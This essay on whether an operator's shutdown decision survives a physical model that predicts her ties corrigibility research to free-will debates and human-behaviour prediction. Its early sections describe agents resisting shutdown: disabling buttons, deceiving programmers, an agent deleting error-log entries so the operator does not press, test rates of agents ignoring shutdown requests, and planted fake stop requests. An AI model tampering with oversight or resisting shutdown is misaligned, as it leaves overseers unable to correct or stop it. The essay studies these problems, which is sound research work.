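# Whether an operator's free choice survives a physical model that fully predicts the operator

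## The shutdown condition and the model that predicts the operator

A designer can instruct an AI agent to stop when a certain event happens, and one natural choice of event is the operator's decision to shut the agent down. The instruction works only if the agent can tell a decision apart from everything else that happens around it. That seems easy enough while the agent thinks of the operator roughly as people think of one another, but harder once it has a physical model that predicts what the operator will do. Many philosophers have argued that a choice isn't free if physics fixes it in advance, and one might go further and doubt that it is a choice at all. The topic therefore connects the AI safety problem of building agents that people can switch off to the much older problem of free will.

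### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the safety problem its standard form. Its toy agent acts, makes an observation, then acts again, and should shut down if the observation belongs to a set labelled "Press". An agent that expects to achieve more while running than while shut down has a reason to use its first action to make a press less likely, say by disabling the button or deceiving its programmers. If shutdown carries the larger payoff, the agent has a reason to cause a press. Utility indifference is a scheme that adjusts the payoffs and is meant to remove any preference about whether the button is pressed, but the resulting agent would still build a tiny arm to press its own button whenever a coin came up tails.

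In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with a "shutdown request" and drops the ban on causing one, since an agent on course for a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Thorstad also thinks the evidence that agents resist shutdown is weaker than the alarm about it suggests. He points out that in one well-known experiment, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. More recently, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 tests in which a shutdown request arrived partway through a task. Across seven models, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests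 on one set of programming tasks and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, where the worst model's rate was 11.7%. Some agents kept working even after verifying the operator's digital signature.

### Why the condition might name a decision

Soares and colleagues define a press by what the agent observes, and that observation can occur without an operator causing it. The tiny arm is one way this can happen, and Biyani and colleagues tested another. They planted stop requests in files and query results that agents read during a task, and gave the agents no way to check the sender. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of the 32 planted requests and Claude Fable 5 on one, though nobody in charge had decided to stop them. Signatures help, but a signature only ties a message to a key, and someone other than the operator may hold that key.

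Thornley calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when we want it to, and he treats the button as a practical means to that end. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same distinction more generally. An agent with the goal of seeing images of gloves could satisfy it by putting a monitor in front of its own webcam, so the designer should aim the goal at the gloves, the cause of the image. Similarly, the shutdown condition should refer to whatever normally causes the button press, which is somebody's decision.

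*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains the reasoning in the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model in which an agent tries to serve a human's preferences without being sure what they are. The agent accepts shutdown because the human's request is evidence that shutting down is the best thing to do. A cat pressing the button provides no such evidence. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the agent must also model the human's interventions as sufficiently rational signals, or its deference degrades.

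European law also separates the decision from the button, though for practical reasons. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" it. A separate item requires that they be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

Because an engineer can't wire a decision to a circuit as they could a button, the agent has to find the decision in its model of the operator. The shutdown condition is therefore only as clear as that model allows.

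### Mara, and what becomes of her decision

Suppose an operator, Mara, will read the agent's error log at 17:00 and press a stop button if it shows more than 10 errors. The agent's instruction is to stop when the operator decides to shut it down. At 16:00, before Mara has opened the log, the agent runs a physical model of the office, the log and Mara. The model predicts that the log will show 14 errors and Mara will press the button. Should the agent stop now, wait until 17:00, or conclude that nothing that happens at 17:00 will count as a decision?

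A change of ontology, meaning a model's inventory of what exists, can produce the last option, odd as it sounds. When the designer wrote the condition, the inventory included a person who reads, weighs and decides. The agent's later model contains neurons, or at a finer grain only particles, and nothing in it is labeled "decision".

Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of such a change, in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, is heat. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that a hot object is one whose particles are moving quickly and at random. They might despair and say that there is no heat, only particles. They would then have *eliminated* heat, leaving the word with nothing to refer to. Or they might say that warm water still contains heat, and that heat is this random motion, in which case they would have *reduced* heat to something in the new physical description.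 Yudkowsky favors the reduction, and he argues that "there is really no such thing as heat" adds a hidden claim about what people should care about to the physics.

Some concepts should be eliminated. Physicists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, which does not exist. Yudkowsky advises someone who had come to value caloric to return to the ordinary notion of warmth and start again, rather than look for the most similar fluid that does exist. A concept can also split. The "heat" of a chili pepper and the heat of a fireplace are different things, so somebody has to choose which of them, or whether both, should take the old concept's place.

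Any of these outcomes is possible for "decision". If the designer meant an event in Mara with no physical cause, a complete physical model contains no such event, and her decision, like caloric, turns out not to exist. If the designer meant the process that leads from Mara's reading of the log to the movement of her hand, the model contains it under another description. Or several neural events might each partly fit the word. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle which, because it is about what to go on valuing, and a shutdown condition also requires the agent to match the decision to an event at a particular time. Even a designer with the right theory of decisions may not be able to make the agent do that. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* observes that we might know exactly what diamonds are and still not know how to find them inside the agent's model.

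### Determinism, and three grades of prediction

People who think prediction threatens freedom usually argue from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Libertarians, in the non-political sense used here, are incompatibilists who believe that people do make free choices and that determinism is therefore false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) traces the incompatibilist case to two requirements, that a free agent could have done otherwise and that she is the ultimate source of what she does.

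Neither demand refers to prediction, and neither determinism nor successful prediction guarantees the other. A deterministic world might be far too complicated for anything inside it to predict. A colleague who knows Mara's rule and has glimpsed the log can predict the press without any physics, but nobody would take that as proof of determinism. The agent's model is supposed to predict much better than the colleague. It is *fully predictive*, meaning that it gives Mara's choice, or its exact probability, for every circumstance she might meet. That description combines three abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others.

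The simplest is naming the outcome. The model's output is "Mara presses", and she presses.

If the laws of nature leave some things to chance, the best possible model gives exact probabilities instead of a certain prediction, perhaps 97% that Mara presses the button and 3% that she doesn't. The probabilities in Thornley's theorems are different because they represent the agent's own beliefs, which might shift if the agent learned more, whereas this model leaves nothing more to learn. The remaining 3% may not give Mara any freedom, since it could be mere noise that makes no difference at the level of human agency, a possibility the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

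The agent can also predict Mara's choice for each thing it might do. If it leaves the log alone, the log shows 14 errors and she presses the button. If it deletes five entries, the log shows 9 and she doesn't press. If it arranges a phone call that keeps her away from her desk all evening, she never reads the log and doesn't press. The agent can make all these predictions before it decides what to do, and so without knowing what Mara will in fact do. The formal work on shutdown already assumes predictions of this kind. Soares and colleagues give their agent a probability of each observation for each first action, and Thornley assigns separate probabilities of a press depending on whether the agent leaves the button alone, tries to prevent the press or tries to cause it.

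The list also gives the agent something to exploit, and the arithmetic of Soares and colleagues shows how much the quality of the prediction matters. Suppose the agent gains 10 from running past 17:00 and loses 1 by deleting the entries, and that deletion is certain to prevent the press. Let *s* be the value the agent puts on being shut down.

- If Mara is certain to press an untouched log, leaving it alone is worth *s* and deleting is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The agent deletes whenever *s* is below 9.
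- If the chance of a press is only one half, leaving the log alone is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × *s*, while deleting is still worth 9. The agent deletes only when *s* is below 8.

The agent therefore tampers over a wider range of payoffs when it is more certain that Mara will press, whether or not her choice is free.

### Three questions about Mara

The forecast raises three separate questions: whether Mara chooses freely, whether she controls whether the agent stops, and whether the condition "the operator decides to shut the agent down" picks out a definite event in the agent's model of the world. These questions can have different answers, even under ordinary physics. It is easy to confuse them and reason that because Mara was bound to press, she had no real choice, so she decided nothing, and the condition never came true.

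Suppose Mara is hallucinating. The log shows 3 errors, she sees 14, and she presses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case of this sort against the idea that freedom is just doing what you want with nothing in your way, since a person with psychosis may do that and still hardly act of her own free will. Yet Mara's decision is as easy to locate as any other, and the agent stops because of it. Most designers would probably want the agent to stop here. A designer who relies on the Off-Switch Game has less reason to want this, since her press is little evidence of whether shutdown is a good idea. Whether the condition requires a free decision, a sane one, or just a decision depends on its purpose.

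Now suppose Mara is well, but a fuse is about to blow and the agent will shut down at 17:00 whatever she chooses. She reads the 14 errors, thinks and presses the button, under no pressure from anyone. If the log had shown 3 errors, she would have left the button alone, and many compatibilists look for this kind of sensitivity to reasons in a free choice. Her decision is also a definite event, but she has no control over whether the agent stops.

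In the last case, the fuse is intact and Mara takes longer to act. At 09:00 she tells herself that anything over 10 errors means shutdown. At 17:00 she reads the log and reaches for the button, then stops to phone a colleague. At 17:06 she presses it. Nobody has interfered with her, and she controls the outcome throughout. The condition as written doesn't settle when she decided to shut the agent down. An agent that dates the decision to 09:00 loses a day's work, and one that dates it to 17:06 runs for six minutes after she first reached for the button. Harms (2026), in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, compares an agent that finds a key term in its design under-specified to one whose human principal has just died. His current best guess is that such an agent should go passive, which means it should stop acting on the world but not switch itself off, because people can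 correct a mistaken agent more easily if it can still listen.

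## When a prediction of a choice must fail, and whether that protects freedom

Suppose the agent now shows Mara the forecast, which she has known nothing about so far. At 16:00 it puts a message on her screen saying that she will press the button. Mara hates being told what she is going to do, so she resolves to do the opposite of whatever prediction she sees. The agent can foresee this too, but it still can't show her a correct prediction, because if it changes the message to say that she won't press the button, she will. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and several have hoped it would show that people keep some freedom in a deterministic world.

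### An equation with no solution

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, rebuilt the puzzle from parts that need not be human. A predictor, S1, and the system whose behavior it has to predict, S2, both belong to one deterministic universe. S2 is going to choose 0 or 1. At a set time before that, S1 must write its prediction P on a slip of paper, and it succeeds if P matches S2's action A. S1 has perfect information and as much computing power as it could need. But S2 gets to see the slip, and S2 is *contrapredictive*, meaning that it does the opposite of any prediction it sees. So A = not-P. Success requires P = A, which leaves S1 looking for a value of P that satisfies

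P = not-P.

No such value exists. If S1 writes 0, S2 does 1, and if S1 writes 1, S2 does 0.

Nothing in this set-up is uncertain. Suppose S1 writes 0 by default whenever it can't find a solution. Then S2 will do 1, and anyone who knows this, including S1, can work out S2's choice in advance. But S1 can't write down the right answer without making it wrong.

Rummens and Cuypers attribute S1's failure to its position inside the universe. An observer outside the universe could know the laws and the initial state, and make predictions that affect nothing inside it. The initial state fixes both P and A, and the observer only has to set its own prediction, P*, equal to A. These three equations in three unknowns always have a solution. For S1 the third equation is P = A, which leaves three equations but only two unknowns. The first two equations already determine P and A, so P = A may hold, but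 nothing guarantees it. Determinism therefore implies *external* predictability, from outside the universe, but not *embedded* predictability, from within it. An AI agent that runs on a computer down the hall from Mara is an embedded predictor.

Embedded predictions still usually work. An astronomer's calculations, for example, have no noticeable effect on the orbit of Jupiter. But when the action depends on the prediction, so that A = f(P), the predictor needs a P for which P = f(P). No such P exists if S2 always does the opposite of what is predicted. If S2 is what Rummens and Cuypers call a fatalist, and does whatever the slip says, both possible predictions satisfy the equation, and S1 will be right whichever one S1 gives.

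S2 can be very simple. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with two lights that flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given "red". Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, includes a short computer program that prompts the user to guess its output and then outputs the opposite. Mara's defiance of the message on her screen is no evidence of a special human power, since a few lines of code can also produce the opposite of what was predicted.

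### Sixty years of argument

Donald MacKay started the debate in 1960 by arguing that a choice stays logically open until the person makes it, even if her brain is deterministic. As *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (Mandayam Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth, 2012) restates his reasoning, Mara can falsify a prediction that she believes, so the prediction is only sure to hold if she disbelieves it. MacKay concluded that it is up to her whether it comes true. Rummens and Cuypers object that his standard for a true prediction was too strict. He required it to hold whether or not Mara heard or believed it, although what she hears and believes helps cause what she does. By that standard, no statement about a future human action is true or false.

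In 1965 Michael Scriven argued for "an essential unpredictability in human behaviour". In his version, the chooser doesn't read the prediction on a slip of paper. She has the same information as the predictor and the same ability to reason from it, so she works out the prediction herself and does something else. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a wrong prediction or none. Rummens and Cuypers think this inference is mistaken, because the information does imply the right answer, as the outside observer shows. But S1 can't *produce* that answer, because producing it is a physical event with effects of its own.

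David Lewis and Jane Richardson answered Scriven in 1966, and Rummens and Cuypers count them among those who turned the puzzle into a race. The predictor works out a forecast, then the chooser's reaction to it, then a corrected forecast, and whoever calculates faster wins. Speed stops mattering if the prediction must be made at a fixed time that leaves S2 time to react. A predictor that may wait until S2 can no longer change course is hardly predicting. But speed still matters in Scriven's own version, and Mara would lose that race because she can't run the agent's model of her in her head.

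The more recent dispute is about what explains the failure. Ismael asks why anyone expected a perfect predictor inside the universe. In Newtonian physics, everything that has happened up to some moment doesn't fix what happens a fraction of a second later unless one adds that there was nothing else, because another body could always have exerted another force. However many facts a predictor collects, it can't tell from them that it has them all. Relativity makes the gap worse. A solar flare that begins at 16:00 can affect Mara's office from about 16:08, but nobody on Earth can have seen it at 16:00. For this sort of reason, Ismael says that information about the total state of the world is really information from the future.

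That seems right, but it protects Mara's freedom very little, since solar flares seldom determine whether people press buttons. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, makes a similar complaint about explanations that appeal to imprecise measurement. Somebody could build the contrary device around a lever with plenty of slack, and a predictor with slightly imprecise information would still know what the device would do. Dorst prefers an answer that Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, gave first and later dropped. On this view, the laws of nature are patterns in the whole history of the world, including its future, so a predictor whose future includes a contrary device can't yet know what the laws are.

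Victor Gijsbers looks for the source in computation instead. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt. He supposed such a program existed and showed how to build a second one that consults the first about its own behavior and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, much as S2 does with the slip. Takács reports in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Gijsbers concludes that neither the slip nor the predictor's place in the universe is essential to the failure. If a system can run the procedure that generates the forecast, it can defeat the forecast, and an outside observer who used the same procedure would fail too. Takács also reports Rummens's reply that this is a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents.

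Syrakos objects more specifically that Turing's result is about what a program will *ever* do, whereas anyone can find out a program's state after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps. A simulation of the next 1,000 years of a person's life can show that he won't say "abibliophobia" in that time, though not that he never will. Mara's decision is due at 17:00, so a forecast of it only has to cover a limited time. Gijsbers's condition isn't met either, because the procedure that generates the forecast is far beyond her abilities.

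Takács sides with Gijsbers and traces the paradox to self-prediction. Peter has a complete model of his own brain and reads on a monitor what he is about to decide. Reading the forecast changes his brain, which makes the forecast out of date, and reading a corrected one would change his brain again. Takács holds that an act is free only if no predictor could calculate it in advance, so she believes the paradox removes the biggest obstacle to free will. But she also allows that a predictor may be right about someone entirely separate from it, and this applies to Mara as long as the agent stays separate from her.

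Syrakos thinks compatibilists should give up on the paradox. He imagines a row of dominoes and a heavy block that props up the last domino when placed in the near slot but lets it fall when placed in the far slot. He then adds a rule that anyone predicting that the domino will fall must put the block in the near slot, and anyone predicting that it will stand must put the block in the far one. Nobody can predict correctly under this rule, even though everybody can see what will happen in each case. Without the word "predict", the instruction is to produce either a propped domino that falls or an unpropped one that stands, and it isn't mysterious that nobody can. Syrakos writes that the paradox arises "not because determinism allows some freedom, but because it does not ...". He would like libertarianism to be true but doesn't think the paradox supports it either.

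Rummens and Cuypers would accept most of this, and they too say that no conclusion about human freedom follows directly. They do argue that a person who learns of a forecast about herself has what they call take-it-or-leave-it control. She can go along with the forecast or reject it, depending on what else she learns. For example, she might reject it if she learns that the predictor means to manipulate her. A deterministic system could have this control, and they only conjecture that it is part of what makes people free. Mara has it over the message on her screen, but not over a forecast she never hears about.

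### Forecasts that stay true when announced

Flat defiance is an extreme case. Suppose Mara is only somewhat contrary, and the agent announces a probability instead of a yes or no. If it tells her that she will press with probability *p*, she presses with probability 0.9 − 0.8*p*. An announcement of 0.9 brings the real chance down to 0.18, and an announcement of 0.18 sends it up to 0.756. If the agent keeps replacing its forecast with the chance that the last one produced, it goes on to 0.295 and 0.664, each time a fifth closer to 0.5 than before. It could also have solved the equation directly:

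*p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*, so 1.8*p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5.

If the agent tells Mara that the chance is 50%, the chance is 50%. The forecast is *self-consistent*, meaning that it accounts for the effect of telling her and is correct.

A response that varies continuously with the announcement always has at least one such point. If f(*p*) is the real chance of the choice when *p* is announced, the gap f(*p*) − *p* can't be negative at *p* = 0, because no probability is below 0, and can't be positive at *p* = 1, because none is above 1. Since f has no jumps, the gap must be zero at some *p* from 0 to 1, and there the announced chance equals the real one. In 1954, Herbert Simon published an argument of this kind about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published one about economic forecasts.

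Someone who always defies a prediction changes their response abruptly at some point. Suppose Mara is certain to press if she reads a predicted probability below 0.5, and certain not to if she reads 0.5 or more. Her probability of pressing drops from 1 to 0 without ever equaling 0.5, the only prediction that could have matched it. If she tossed a fair coin on reading exactly 0.5, that prediction would be self-consistent. S1 ruled out even this, because its slip could show only a 0 or a 1. Game theorists face a related problem when they assume that all players foresee one another's choices perfectly. Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, looks for outcomes that players would still play towards if they knew them in advance. Some games have no such outcome.

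A self-consistent forecast can still strongly influence the person who hears it. If Mara would have pressed with probability 0.97 had the agent kept quiet, announcing an accurate forecast of 0.5 nearly halves the chance of a shutdown. If several forecasts are self-consistent, as they are for the fatalist, the predictor can choose which one comes true.

### Alice's sealed envelope

The arguments so far depend on the person learning the prediction before she acts, or being able to work it out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is unimpressed by them for that reason. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he imagines that Alice predicts what Bob will do, seals the prediction in an envelope and lets him open it afterwards. She could instead use a cryptographic commitment, giving Bob a scrambled version at the start and the key once he has acted. Aaronson thinks that if Alice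 were reliably right, this would probably change Bob's idea of himself as radically as knowing the predictions beforehand would.

Bob also can't count on being too complicated to predict. A theorem in computer science, related to Turing's, implies that predicting a system can take about as much computation as the system itself performs. But Alice can have more computing power than Bob, and she needs only slightly more. The only obstacle Aaronson takes seriously is physical. Alice might be unable to gather the information she needs about Bob.

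He builds his own proposal on this, starting with a distinction between two kinds of compatibilist. *Weak* compatibilists believe a person can be free in a universe that runs on impersonal laws. *Strong* compatibilists believe she can be free even if somebody actually builds a machine that predicts all her choices, or gives their exact probabilities, and she can check its record afterwards. The agent's fully predictive model of Mara is such a machine. Aaronson's view is consistent with weak compatibilism but conflicts with strong compatibilism.

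Ordinary chance doesn't make a choice free, in Aaronson's opinion. Physics gives only the odds that a radioactive nucleus will decay, yet nobody thinks the nucleus is free. If a robot got its random numbers from such decays, and an engineer replaced them with a simulation, it would be odd to say that the robot had lost its free will. Aaronson looks instead for what economists call *Knightian* uncertainty, after Frank Knight, which no agreed probability describes. Almost any reasonable person would put the same odds on the last digit of the Dow Jones average being even three weeks from now, but there are no agreed odds on humanity making contact with aliens within 500 years.

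Aaronson suggests that a law-governed world could get Knightian uncertainty from the initial state of the universe. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics says that no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, and measuring such a state extracts only a little of its information and destroys the rest. Some quantum states might therefore have survived from the Big Bang unrecorded, with no way for a predictor to read them now. He calls a quantum bit a *freebit* if even the most complete physical description of it involves Knightian uncertainty. A freebit might reach a brain, perhaps as a photon that slightly alters the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel in one neuron, and the brain's chaotic dynamics might amplify the difference until it changed a decision. No machine, however advanced, could then predict that decision or even give its probability.

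The conditions are strict. A photon from a laser wouldn't meet them, because a predictor could measure the laser without disturbing it and ignore everything before that. The photons of the cosmic microwave background are better candidates, since many have traveled undisturbed for most of the history of the universe. But they were emitted about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, which leaves the earlier period to explain. They also don't reach a person at the bottom of a deep mine, so she might lose her freedom until she came back up. Aaronson raises both difficulties and says he remains skeptical of the whole picture, but he defends it as coherent and open to refutation by experiment. It would also give him a way around the consequence argument, which holds that no choice is free if it follows from a past that nobody can alter, because he denies that the microscopic past is settled in the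 required sense.

### Does freedom need unpredictability?

Aaronson thinks unpredictability is necessary for free will, though not the same thing. He argues for this mostly by posing a challenge. If outsiders could predict everything a person did, in practice and not just in principle, why not admit that they fully understood why she acted as she did, and stop talking of free will?

Rummens and Cuypers hold that unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom. The contrary machine shows that it isn't sufficient. To see why it isn't necessary, suppose somebody predicts that you will help your neighbor fix his shed tomorrow. The prediction fits your character, you see no good reason not to help, and you do. It's hard to see how the correct prediction made you any less free. Mandayam Nayakar and colleagues, who have a much more demanding idea of freedom, agree that a free choice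 can be predictable. They are libertarians who believe that free will overrides physical causes, and they describe a Saint who can always resist temptation and so always chooses the good. Anyone who knows that she is a Saint can predict the moral quality of everything she does, because her free will is so strong.

One can also answer Aaronson's challenge directly. What makes Mara tick, in this decision, is that she reads error logs and shuts down agents that have made more than 10 errors. A complete physical account of her would include that, though it might be hard to find. If a freebit occasionally reversed her verdict on a log with 14 errors, at no particular rate, nobody could predict her perfectly. But she would gain nothing that a person would want from freedom, and her employer would be right to worry. A defender of freebits might say that they should matter only when her reasons are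 evenly balanced. Even then, it isn't obvious why an unquantifiable influence should be more *hers* than the roulette wheel Aaronson rejects.

If the freebit picture is true, nobody can have a fully predictive model of any brain that freebits influence. The agent's forecast of Mara might still hold, because 14 errors is well over the limit of 10 and a tiny disturbance would probably make no difference.

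### Acting on a secret forecast

Alice's envelope works because she does nothing with her prediction until Bob has acted. An agent that modeled Mara would probably act on its forecast, and its actions may reveal the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the paradox requires only that the action depend in some way on the prediction, which can happen without an announcement. To prevent any such dependence, a predictor would need what Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", which lets information in but no influence out, and no physical system has one.

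Suppose the agent says nothing to Mara but saves its work and closes its files whenever it thinks she is more likely than not to press. If Mara sees it winding down, she assumes that a colleague has already dealt with the problem and goes home, so the chance that she presses is only 0.1. If she sees nothing unusual, she stays, reads the log and presses with probability 0.95. A forecast above 0.5 therefore makes the actual chance 0.1, and a forecast of 0.5 or less makes it 0.95, so no forecast is correct. Mara isn't defying the forecast, since she doesn't know it exists. No forecast can be correct because the agent's own rule changes its behavior abruptly at 0.5. The agent could avoid this by saving its work at 16:30 every day whatever it expected, since Mara would then learn nothing from its behavior.

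The same thing happens if the agent treats its forecast as satisfying the shutdown condition. At 16:00 it predicts that Mara will decide to shut it down, so it stops. At 17:00 she finds it already off and has nothing to decide, so the forecast was false. If the agent had predicted no such decision, it would have kept running, and she would have read the 14 errors and pressed the button. This is P = not-P again, but this time the operator cooperates fully and the agent's own response to its forecast makes the forecast false.

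The agent can still make conditional predictions, such as that she will press if it keeps running and leaves the log alone, and that she won't if it stops at 16:00. These can both be true. S1 could likewise predict how S2 would respond to either slip. Conditional predictions are also enough for tampering, since an agent that deletes entries from the log can correctly predict that she won't press.

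## How well human choices are predicted, and what people say about a predicted choice

Nobody has a model of a person that comes close to the agent's model of Mara. Researchers have tried to predict choices from brain activity measured just before a person acts and, more recently, by training computer models on what people have said and done. The brain experiments did the most to make prediction look like a threat to free will.

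### Reading a choice from the brain

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to watch a clock, flex a wrist whenever they decided to, and note when they felt the urge to move. According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, people felt the urge about 200 milliseconds before they moved, but a change in the brain's electrical activity called the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting it, though he thought the person could still veto it. He found the signal by averaging recordings of many movements that had already happened, so he hadn't predicted any of them.

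In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain activity to predict a simple choice. Their subjects lay in a scanner and pressed a button with the left or right index finger whenever they liked, while a program learned which patterns of activity came before each. According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, the program picked the correct hand 55–60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, up to seven seconds before the subjects said they were aware of deciding. The same group repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in Bode, He and colleagues (2011), *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*. But as *Free will debates* points out, the early activity has more than one interpretation. A score of 60% could come from a finished decision or from a slight leaning towards one hand that the person might still overcome.

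Itzhak Fried and colleagues did better in 2011 by recording single neurons in 12 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Using 256 neurons from an area that helps prepare movements, they could predict a patient's decision to move with more than 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the time the patient reported deciding.

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation of Libet's signal in 2012. On their account, brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a movement begins when the activity crosses a threshold. If a researcher lines up many recordings at the moment of movement and averages them, the average will rise gradually beforehand because the researcher has selected only stretches that ended in a crossing. If they are right, the start of the rise doesn't show that the brain has already decided. The signal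 may also occur only before choices that don't matter. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites Uri Maoz and colleagues, who found no readiness potential before deliberate choices, and Mara's choice is deliberate.

In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late a person can back out of a movement. A computer monitored each subject for a readiness potential and showed a stop signal when it detected one. Subjects could cancel the movement only if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before they would have moved. *Probing for Intentions* also gives an earlier estimate of 130 milliseconds. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, from the same group, advises against using such brain signals to trigger anything critical, because the person loses the chance to reconsider. If the agent had shut down at the first sign that Mara was about to move, it would have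 stopped when she first reached for the button, even if the phone call to her colleague would have changed her mind.

### Predicting choices from past behavior

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a large language model further trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur uses the instructions and everything a person has seen and done so far to assign a probability to each thing she might do next. The researchers tested it on people whose data they had left out of training. They scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice, so a lower score is better. Centaur averaged 0.44 and specialized psychological models averaged 0.56, which correspond to probabilities of about 64% and 57% for the actual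 choice. With two options, assigning equal probabilities would give 50%.

It's hard to know how much of the remaining error anyone could remove. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 models of very different sizes on the same transcripts. On a selection of tasks from familiar experiments with new people, the eight most comparable models scored between 0.509 and 0.537, as though they had all reached a *noise ceiling*, the best score any predictor could achieve given the randomness in people's responses. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the training method might have limited the scores instead. Even a true noise ceiling for models that read transcripts needn't apply to a physical model, since what looks like randomness in a transcript might depend on how the person slept or which of her neurons had just fired.

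A small model can predict human choices well. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model called CORE from a few established principles of learning and memory, such as that people store what they failed to predict from memory. CORE has about 450,000 parameters, while Centaur has some 70 billion. On a newer collection of experiments, CORE predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, though Centaur's training had covered only part of that collection. CORE's score works out at about 0.44 per choice, or 64%, which is about the same as Centaur's, but the two scores come from different experiments.

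Predicting someone's next choice is easier than simulating their behavior through a whole task. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a task in which people repeatedly pick one of two options. One option pays off more often until the odds reverse without warning. The rule "same as last time" predicts most choices correctly, because people usually stick with an option. But a simulated person who followed that rule would never adapt to the reversal. When Namazova and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back into it, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched at all. Centaur's developers had reported humanlike behavior in such simulations, including on a second task where Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur diverged from people.

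The agent has the same problem with Mara if it predicts her choices only from her habits. Suppose every log so far has shown fewer than 10 errors and she has never pressed the button. A model that always predicts "no press" has been right every time, but it doesn't help predict what she will do when a log shows 14 errors. A fully predictive model must also predict her choice in circumstances she has never faced.

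### Predicting a particular person

Centaur's only information about a person is what she has done in the experiment. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave various language models people's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, but this hardly changed the predictions of individual responses. A *digital twin* takes this approach further. It is usually a language model prompted with extensive information about one person to simulate her answers.

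Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the November 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5 reads a person's interview and survey answers and predicts her other responses. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used people's answers to more than 500 questions to build digital twins of them, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. They scored each twin by how close its answer was to the person's. For example, if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833.

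| Task | Random guessing | No personal information | Personal information | The person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, share correct (Park and colleagues) | 35% | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Economic games, average error, lower is better (Park and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| New studies, closeness of answer (Peng and colleagues) | 0.629 | 0.734 | 0.748 | – |

For the survey, the baseline without personal information is to give everybody the most common answer, which is right 59.3% of the time. The simulations close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the rate at which people repeat their own answers when retested. Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the retest rate instead, which gives 92% here, but the most common answer scores 75% by the same measure. A fully predictive model of somebody could exceed the retest rate,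 because it would also predict which answers she was going to change.

In the economic games, the simulations did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. This is discouraging for predicting people's actions, such as Mara's button press, and not just what they say about themselves.

Peng and colleagues found that personal information improved their twins' score by only 0.014. It helped somewhat in telling people apart, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was still only about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Their test was probably harder than that of Park and colleagues, who predicted survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey.

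A set of digital twins can get the average right while containing almost no information about the individuals. Shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants, for example, would leave the average unchanged but match the answers to the wrong people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found something close to this in actual digital twins, which could reproduce average effects but carried little information about who differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that a model can achieve a low average error on personality questionnaires by staying close to what people in general would say.

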